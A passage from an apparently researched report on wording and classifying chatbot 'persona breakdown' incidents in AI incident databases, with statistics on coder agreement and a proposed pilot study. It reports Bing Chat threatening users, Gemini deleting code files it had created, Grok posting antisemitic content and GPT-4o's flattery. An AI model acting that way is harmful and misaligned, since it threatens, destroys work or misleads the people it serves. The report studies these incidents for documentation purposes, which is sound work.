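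Some mechanical descriptions also take a side on whether chatbots have feelings, which is an open question. Vice called chatbots "fancy autocomplete programs" and insisted that Bing had not experienced emotions, though it admitted in the same article that it was unclear why the model was prone to declaring love. Vice also used human language itself, describing Bing as "really, really dumb" and as "messing with" users' heads. It may well be right about emotions, and the role-play account explains how such text could arise without any feeling behind it. But researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have experiences, and an editor can't settle the matter from a strange transcript. The entry can report a declaration of love without taking either side.

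### A rule for writing the entry

1. **Quote the output.** Choose a short passage that shows the departure from the intended persona.
2. **Describe its form and target.** Write "a threat to a user" or "insults about itself", and leave out any mood that might lie behind the words.
3. **Attribute every interpretation.** Name whoever called the output a bug, a joke or a sign of distress.
4. **Keep the cause out of the title.** Put it in the description, with its source.

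The second step works best with nouns that name the text. "Bing generated a threat" describes a message, while "Bing turned on its user" adds a motive. Even a harmless-looking verb can imply a motive. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) criticises a Washington Post article for reporting that LaMDA, a Google language model, "was able to change" an engineer's mind. With an "AI" as the subject, this wording suggests that the system set out to persuade him, although something without motives, such as bad weather, can also change someone's mind.

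Much of this rule comes from the database's guide, in which Atherton and McGregor ask editors to leave out moral judgement, speculative motives and technical claims that the sources do not establish. They also prefer titles that will not need rewriting as a case develops, which is a good reason to omit even a confirmed cause. A title written on 9 July 2025 from Musk's explanation of the Grok posts would have needed changing three days later.

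The three rewrites below stay near the 500 characters that the guide suggests for a description.

#### Bing's "unintended persona"

During a two-hour conversation on 14 February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat repeatedly generated declarations of love to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. One message read, "You're not happily married." Other users reported similar messages. Roose wrote that the conversation left him "deeply unsettled". Microsoft said that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and limited users to five turns per session.

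The revised description omits "hallucinated" and "make up facts" because a separate record covers Bing's factual errors. It replaces "emulate emotions" with a quotation so readers can judge the tone for themselves. It keeps "confuse" but attributes that explanation to Microsoft. The title doesn't need "reportedly" because the newspaper published the transcript.

#### Bing's threats

> **Microsoft's Bing Chat Reportedly Generated Threats Against Users**
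>
> In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat generated threatening messages to at least two users. Its messages to Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's instructions, included "My rules are more important than not harming you" and a warning that it might report him to the authorities. A screen recording by Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, shows a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin him appear and then disappear. Microsoft later limited the length of conversations.

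"Generated threats" avoids the ambiguity of "declared threats". The Japanese description also mentions death threats, which the rewrite omits because the messages quoted here contain none. An editor who finds one in the full recording should quote it. The Japanese text uses *jinbutsu*, a word for a person or figure, where the English record of Roose's conversation uses "persona". Relying less on the word "persona" makes translation software less likely to turn a character into a person.

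#### Gemini's loops

> **Google Gemini Reportedly Generated Repeated Insults About Itself**
>
> Between June and early August 2025, users of Google's Gemini chatbot posted conversations in which it generated repeated insults about itself, such as "I am a failure", after they asked for help with coding and other tasks. In one conversation, it also deleted code files it had created. A Google DeepMind manager called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said a fix was in progress.

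The rewrite moves Google's explanation from the title to the description. It replaces "self-loathing" with "insults about itself" and drops the phrase about Gemini entering an "apparent mode", which is a guess about its internal state. It also adds a mention of the deleted files to the description, which should state the harm.

The words "wrote" and "insults" are worth keeping because they describe the text and help a researcher identify the kind of episode, though Bender and Inie would probably still object to them.

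### Whether emotive wording affected the machine-assigned codes

Emotive news coverage may have influenced the codes that software gave these records, though this is only a hypothesis. If so, the influence on the MIT codes probably came from the attached news reports, because Mylius and the MIT AI Risk Initiative both say the software processes the raw reports. The phrase "moody and combative", from a Washington Post story about Bing, is therefore more likely to have influenced the codes than "emulate emotions", from the database's own description.

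The existing codes are inconclusive. The software filed the record containing Roose's conversation under overreliance, possibly because of all the talk of feelings. But it filed the Gemini record under lack of robustness, even though reports described Gemini as "depressed" and having a "total meltdown". Those reports also contained the words "glitch" and "bug", which could have led the software to choose that code.

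There is some evidence that the risk is small. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used a language model to assign several labels, including an MIT subdomain, and compared its choices with a human coder's on 100 incidents. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. However, an emotive article could sway a person and a model in the same direction, and kappa would not reveal it. The pilot study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative has the same limitation, since it compared software with human reviewers and did not compare different wordings.

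A direct test would keep the facts fixed and change only the language:

1. Choose 60 incidents, including persona breakdowns, other chatbot failures and some cases without a chatbot.
2. Rewrite each set of news reports in plain language. Keep every fact and every quotation from the chatbot, and have a second person check that nothing else has changed.
3. Run the classifier three times on each rewritten set and keep the code that appears at least twice. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used this method on AIID's descriptions.
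4. Do the same with the original reports, then repeat it on the same originals to measure how much the codes vary by chance.
5. Give the two versions to separate groups of human coders, to find out whether the wording affects people as well.

Suppose the code differs between the original and plain versions for 15 of the 60 incidents, but between the two rounds on the originals for only six. The wording would then account for roughly

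15/60 − 6/60 = 15 percentage points.

If the two numbers were about equal, the hypothesis would have failed. The researchers should also predict beforehand that emotive versions will move towards overreliance or toxic content, and plain versions towards lack of robustness.

A study requiring less work could score the existing reports with *AnthroScore* (2024), an automatic measure of human-like descriptions, and look for a correlation with the codes. The result would be hard to interpret, because people probably describe stranger episodes in more human-like terms. There may also be few plain reports to compare, since *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) found human-like descriptions of AI in 88 percent of a sample of news articles.

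The OECD's monitor needs a separate test because wording could affect whether an event counts as an incident. According to the OECD, an event takes the most common classification among its articles. If two of three articles about a chatbot's threats are classified as incidents and the third as a hazard, the event is an incident. If plainer wording changed one of those two classifications to hazard, the event would become a hazard, even though the chatbot's messages were the same.

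## A new category, an extra field or an existing label

Careful wording improves a single entry, but researchers also need a consistent way to find others like it. A database could record persona breakdown in three ways:

- **Exclusive category:** Persona breakdown joins a list from which the coder must choose one item, such as the MIT domains.
- **Optional field:** The coder records harm and cause as before, then states separately whether the chatbot's persona broke down.
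- **Existing labels:** The coder files the harm under toxic content and the fault under robustness failure, and the database adds nothing.

### The case for each design

An exclusive category would be the easiest to notice and count. Each incident would have one label, so the totals would add up, and persona breakdown would appear in published charts next to misinformation. Other researchers have added categories when the existing ones did not fit. Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and added a harm called "overburdening ecosystems" for cases such as magazines swamped with AI-written submissions. They found 26 of them. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* and added types such as sexualisation and dependency because general-purpose types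 lost too much information.

The best argument for keeping the existing labels is that incidents stay comparable over time. Sidhu and colleagues list revisions that break this comparability as an open problem in incident classification. Existing labels also require less guesswork. A coder can see an insult in a screenshot, but has to look elsewhere for evidence of the character the operator intended.

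Persona breakdown is neither a harm nor a cause, so an optional field could record it without replacing any other label. The field could use the format of GMF's tags, for which Pittaras and McGregor suggest a name of one to three words and a description of up to 30. A tag for persona breakdown could be described as follows: "Without being asked, a chatbot departs from its intended persona for several replies or across users, and either presents a different self or behaves this way on unrelated subjects." The main drawback is that coders can easily skip an optional field.

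### Where persona episodes fall in an existing scheme

Li and colleagues' scheme lists 41 harms and 14 failure modes. Coders could give each incident up to two harms and as many failure modes as applied, so they avoided the forced choice that split Sydney across three MIT domains. The placements below are suggestions, and the numbers show how many of the 499 incidents received each code.

| Episode | Closest harm | Closest failure mode |
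|---|---|---|
| Bing's threats | Harassment, abuse or intimidation (12) | Failure to comply with contextual norms (36) |
| Bing's declarations of love | Emotional distress (5) | Failure to comply with contextual norms (36) |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Toxic content (48) | Failure to comply with contextual norms (36) or failure of safety guardrails (13) |
| Copilot's "SupremacyAGI" | Emotional distress (5) | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19) |
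| Gemini's loops | Loss of confidence or trust (58) | Failure to comply with contextual norms (36) |

This supports using existing labels more strongly than the MIT codes do. "Failure to comply with contextual norms" means that a system fails to meet users' expectations, and the label could group four of these five episodes. A researcher would have to read 36 incidents, compared with 253 under the MIT code for lack of robustness. However, the definition gives gibberish and parroting as examples, so ChatGPT's gibberish would appear in the same search.

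The label also became much broader when other researchers used it. Jiao and colleagues, who followed Li and colleagues' approach, filed 398 of their 1,331 incidents (30 percent) under violation of contextual norms, compared with 7 percent in the earlier study. In one example, Snapchat's My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Nothing in that description suggests that the chatbot's character had changed. Some of the increase must come from the later study's focus on children, but a researcher looking for persona breakdowns would still have to read hundreds of unrelated cases.

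### Whether coders would agree

Li and colleagues publish no agreement statistic. Two of them practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. The discussions probably improved the labels, but they don't show how often two people would choose the same label without talking. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records in their Agent Incident Registry, but rightly chose not to report agreement because that person could see the existing labels.

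Several other projects do publish figures:

- Jiao and colleagues compared two coders' labels on a random sample before any discussion.
- Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a way for hospitals to review AI failures. Two of them classified a few illustrative cases.
- In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and one other annotator sorted incidents into six classes of failure.
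- *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) checked engineers' labels for the root causes of production faults.
- For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers identified the work tasks involved in each incident.

| Study | What the coders judged | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | 150 incidents | α = 0.73 |
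| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 incidents | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Worst-case flag (yes or no) | 150 incidents | κ = 0.58 |
| Mui and colleagues | Four entries per case | 5 cases | 20 of 20 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Failure class | 20 incidents | κ = 1.00 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause | 31 incidents | κ = 0.89 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Tasks involved | 100 incidents | κ = 0.89 |

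Krippendorff's alpha (α) and Cohen's kappa (κ) both measure agreement between raters and correct for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

The perfect scores come from very small samples. Jiao and colleagues' figures are the best guide for persona breakdown, because their coders worked from public reports and had to apply disputed categories. Agreement was lowest where boundaries were unclear, such as between violating contextual norms and breaking governance rules. An exclusive category for persona breakdown would create more unclear boundaries, because coders would have to separate it from toxic content, overreliance and robustness failure every time.

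The optional field could also be filled in inconsistently. Jiao and colleagues' lowest figure, 0.58, is for a yes-or-no flag, and a persona field would probably be one too. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it.

#### Why a rare label is harder

Kappa also depends on how common a label is. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 records describes a persona breakdown. They disagree on ten records, and each coder is the only one to say yes for five of them. The table compares a fairly common label with a rare one.

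| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 12 | 2 |
| Only one says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 78 | 88 |
| Yes answers from each coder | 17 | 7 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.17² + 0.83² = 0.718 | 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.870 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.718) ÷ (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.65 | (0.90 − 0.870) ÷ (1 − 0.870) ≈ 0.23 |

The coders agree on 90 percent of the records in both cases, but kappa is 0.65 in one and 0.23 in the other. *SoK* (2026), a study of cybersecurity incident response, interprets kappa using the Landis and Koch scale, on which 0.65 is "substantial" and 0.23 is "fair". When a label is rare, two coders who mostly say no will agree most of the time by chance, so 90 percent agreement is less impressive.

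The low kappa is a useful warning that a search for the rare label would return mostly disputed cases. Both coders marked yes on only 2 of the 12 records that at least one of them had given the rare label, compared with 12 of 22 for the common label. The percentage of agreement does not show this. If one coder answered no every time without reading the records, the two would still agree on 93 percent of them, but kappa would be 0.

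Kappa is also imprecise when few records have the label. A rough standard error is

√(pₒ(1 − pₒ) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where n is the number of records and pₒ and pₑ are the observed and chance agreement. For the rare label this gives 0.23, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.68. A real example is *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents. With only 17 entries to compare, its weighted kappa was 0.20 and the 90 percent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, which includes chance-level agreement.

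Anyone testing a persona label should therefore publish kappa along with all four counts (cases marked yes by both coders, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither). A low kappa might mean the definition is poor, but if only two or three cases were marked yes by both coders, it might also mean the test was too small.

### Finding similar cases and choosing a remedy

An exclusive category would put Sydney, Grok's July posts and Gemini's loops in one list. But Grok's posts would disappear from searches for toxic content, which is a serious loss for anyone studying antisemitism. An optional field would let researchers search for persona breakdown, toxic content or both. Keeping only the existing labels would leave Grok's posts with other hate speech, but Sydney's declarations of love would remain hard to find.

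None of the designs would identify a remedy without information about the cause. Microsoft shortened Sydney's conversations, OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, and xAI removed a faulty update from Grok. An engineer could not have chosen among these remedies from the label "persona breakdown". The label "toxic content" might lead an engineer to add a filter, which might have blocked Grok's worst posts but left the faulty instructions in place.

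Mui and colleagues deal with this by recording the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care and the corrective action separately. In one of their cases, a patient's record was incomplete and an outside pill bottle suggested taking methotrexate daily. The AI accepted this and failed to recognise the danger of confusing daily with weekly doses. The proposed remedies include an automatic check on how often the drug is prescribed and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. These remedies follow from the trigger and mechanism, and the label "inappropriate recommendation" alone would not have suggested them. An incident database could similarly record what the operator changed and whether the change worked, whichever design it used for persona breakdown.

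### Few cases and incomplete records

Under the decision rule, six well-known episodes count as persona breakdowns: Tay, Sydney, GPT-4o's flattery, Gemini's loops, Yuanbao's replies in January 2026 and Grok's posts in July 2025. Only Sydney reaches the "known" level. Nobody has searched the databases systematically, so the real number of cases could be much higher. Even 16 cases would be only 1 percent of the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker.

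A small number of cases does not rule out a label. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* reports that two earlier harm schemes were tested on few incidents, AIAAIC's on 39 and GMF's on 41. Several harms in the paper's own scheme have only one incident each, and Jiao and colleagues found no incidents for 14 of the individual-level harm types in their codebook. But these are detailed types within larger groups, and a main category with only a handful of cases would be hard to justify. A rise from two cases one year to four the next would also not establish a trend.

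#### Adding the label to old records

An exclusive category would require a large recoding project, because any record now filed under toxic content, overreliance or robustness failure might have to move. If editors recoded only the famous cases, persona breakdown would seem to affect mainly famous chatbots. Editors could fill in an optional field gradually without changing the old codes.

Many old records will not contain enough evidence for a verdict. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* notes that these databases often lack details such as version numbers. Without the version, an editor may not know which system prompt or behaviour document to use as the baseline.

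Kumar and colleagues' registry is a useful model for handling incomplete evidence. It requires fields for the agent's role, autonomy and tools, for what triggered the event, and for how any guardrail performed. Each record also needs a source and an exact quotation, and coders mark a field as missing if the sources do not support an answer.

However, making a field compulsory did not ensure that the sources contained the evidence to fill it. Guardrail performance is unknown in 390 of the 487 records (80 percent), and tool access is unknown in all 487. Kumar and colleagues therefore leave poorly supported fields out of their analysis. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect which incidents they collect and how they code them.

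A persona field should likewise distinguish "no" from "undetermined" and "not assessed". The registry could not replace such a field because it excludes text-only jailbreaks without a concrete security or safety failure and requires a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use. Gemini's loops might qualify because Gemini deleted files, but its "Please die" message probably would not.

Software could help with the backlog. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, a language model's codes agreed with the researchers' consensus at a kappa of 0.76. Kappa rose to 0.97 after the researchers refined the prompt, but they tested it on the same 100 incidents, so the higher figure probably overstates agreement on new ones.

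Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms for a rare label. Suppose 16 of 1,600 records describe persona breakdowns. A classifier that finds 15 of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 1,584 records would produce about 48 false alarms. Only 15 of its 63 flags, or 24 percent, would be correct. An editor could check 63 records in a few days, but publishing them unchecked would make persona breakdown look about four times as common as it is.

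### Three versions of the Grok record

Most of a complete record for Grok's July posts would be the same under all three designs.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Title | xAI's Grok Generated Antisemitic Posts on X |
| Date | 8 July 2025 |
| System | Grok's public account on X (exact model version missing) |
| Developer and operator | xAI |
| Harmed parties | Jewish users of X |
| Status | Incident |
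| Severity | Realised harm 2, people exposed 3, duration 1, vulnerability 2, power to act 1 |
| Origin | Operator-induced (known), user-elicited (potential) |
| Mechanism | Changed instructions (known for the update, potential for the three lines), internal change unknown |
| Operator's response | Deleted posts, removed the update and published an explanation on 12 July |
| Missing evidence | Full threads, the first use of "MechaHitler" and the rate of hateful replies |

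The description would also be the same:

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok generated antisemitic posts on X. It called itself "MechaHitler" and told one user that Adolf Hitler was the historical figure best suited to deal with a supposed problem it had linked to Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts that day. Elon Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July, xAI blamed a code update that had added old instructions to Grok's prompt.

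The remaining entries depend on the design.

| Entry | Exclusive category | Optional field | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk label | Persona breakdown (potential) | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content and 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| Persona field | Not available | Potential | Not available |
| Known criteria | Not recorded | Departure, persistence | Not recorded |
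| Potential criteria | Not recorded | No request, different self, spread | Not recorded |
| Baseline | Not recorded | xAI's published prompt and its later reference to "intended behavior" | Not recorded |

The last column is too favourable, because the MIT scheme allows only one label, so the record in the AI Incident Database would stay as it is now.

The optional field would lead both readers comparing chatbots that changed character and readers studying hate speech to Grok. The exclusive category would help only the first group, and the existing labels only the second. The optional field also shows that the verdict is uncertain and which criteria an editor could settle by recovering the full threads. From the existing labels alone, a reader could not tell Grok's posts from a single hateful reply that a user had requested.

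The optional field takes the most work because an editor has to find a baseline and assess five criteria. But most incidents don't involve a chatbot, so the editor could immediately enter "not applicable" for them. Under either of the other designs, an editor could add the same evidence to the notes, but researchers would find it hard to search for there.

### A pilot to choose between the designs

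The optional field is the best provisional choice, but its advantages depend on coders applying it consistently. A pilot with six coders and 180 records could test whether they do.

1. **Choose the records.** Take 60 possible persona breakdowns, found by searching for terms such as "threatened", "declared love" and "called itself". Add 60 other chatbot failures, including factual errors, single abusive replies and companions that stayed in character. Draw the last 60 at random from the rest of the database. If the search finds fewer than 60 candidates, use them all and report the shortage, which would count against a main category.
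2. **Prepare the evidence.** Give the coders the same reports, transcripts and baseline documents for each record, without its existing labels.
3. **Rotate the designs.** Divide the records into three blocks of 60, with 20 of each kind in every block. Each pair of coders uses a different design for each block, so an unusually careful pair cannot make one design look better. The coders work separately and do not discuss their answers until the end.

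| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | Exclusive category | Optional field | Existing labels |
| Pair B | Optional field | Existing labels | Exclusive category |
| Pair C | Existing labels | Exclusive category | Optional field |

4. **Measure agreement.** Report the four counts and kappa for persona breakdown, and agreement on the harm and cause labels too. If coders apply the persona label to 30 percent of the 180 records and agree on 90 percent, kappa will be about 0.76, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.87. That would be precise enough to be useful, but it would apply only to a sample with many likely cases. The 60 random records show how often coders apply the label where it does not belong.
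5. **Test the searches.** Ask researchers who did not code the records to group similar incidents from the descriptions alone. Other researchers then try to find those groups using each design's labels. The people doing the grouping should not see the persona definition, or the new label would have an unfair advantage.
6. **Test the remedies.** Show engineers the coded entries for incidents whose cause is known, and ask what they would investigate first. Compare their answers with what the operator eventually fixed.
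7. **Record the cost.** Measure the time spent on each record and the share of candidates that end up "undetermined".

The organisers should set the thresholds before anyone starts coding. A reasonable standard would be to adopt the optional field if it meets three conditions:

- both coders mark at least two-thirds of the records that either of them marks;
- searches find at least 20 percentage points more of the similar cases than they do with existing labels, without returning a larger share of irrelevant ones;
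- coders reach a verdict on at least half of the candidates.

The exclusive category should replace the field only if it also makes persona breakdowns easier to find and if searches for particular harms work just as well. If neither design meets its standard, the database should keep its existing labels and have editors link related records by hand.
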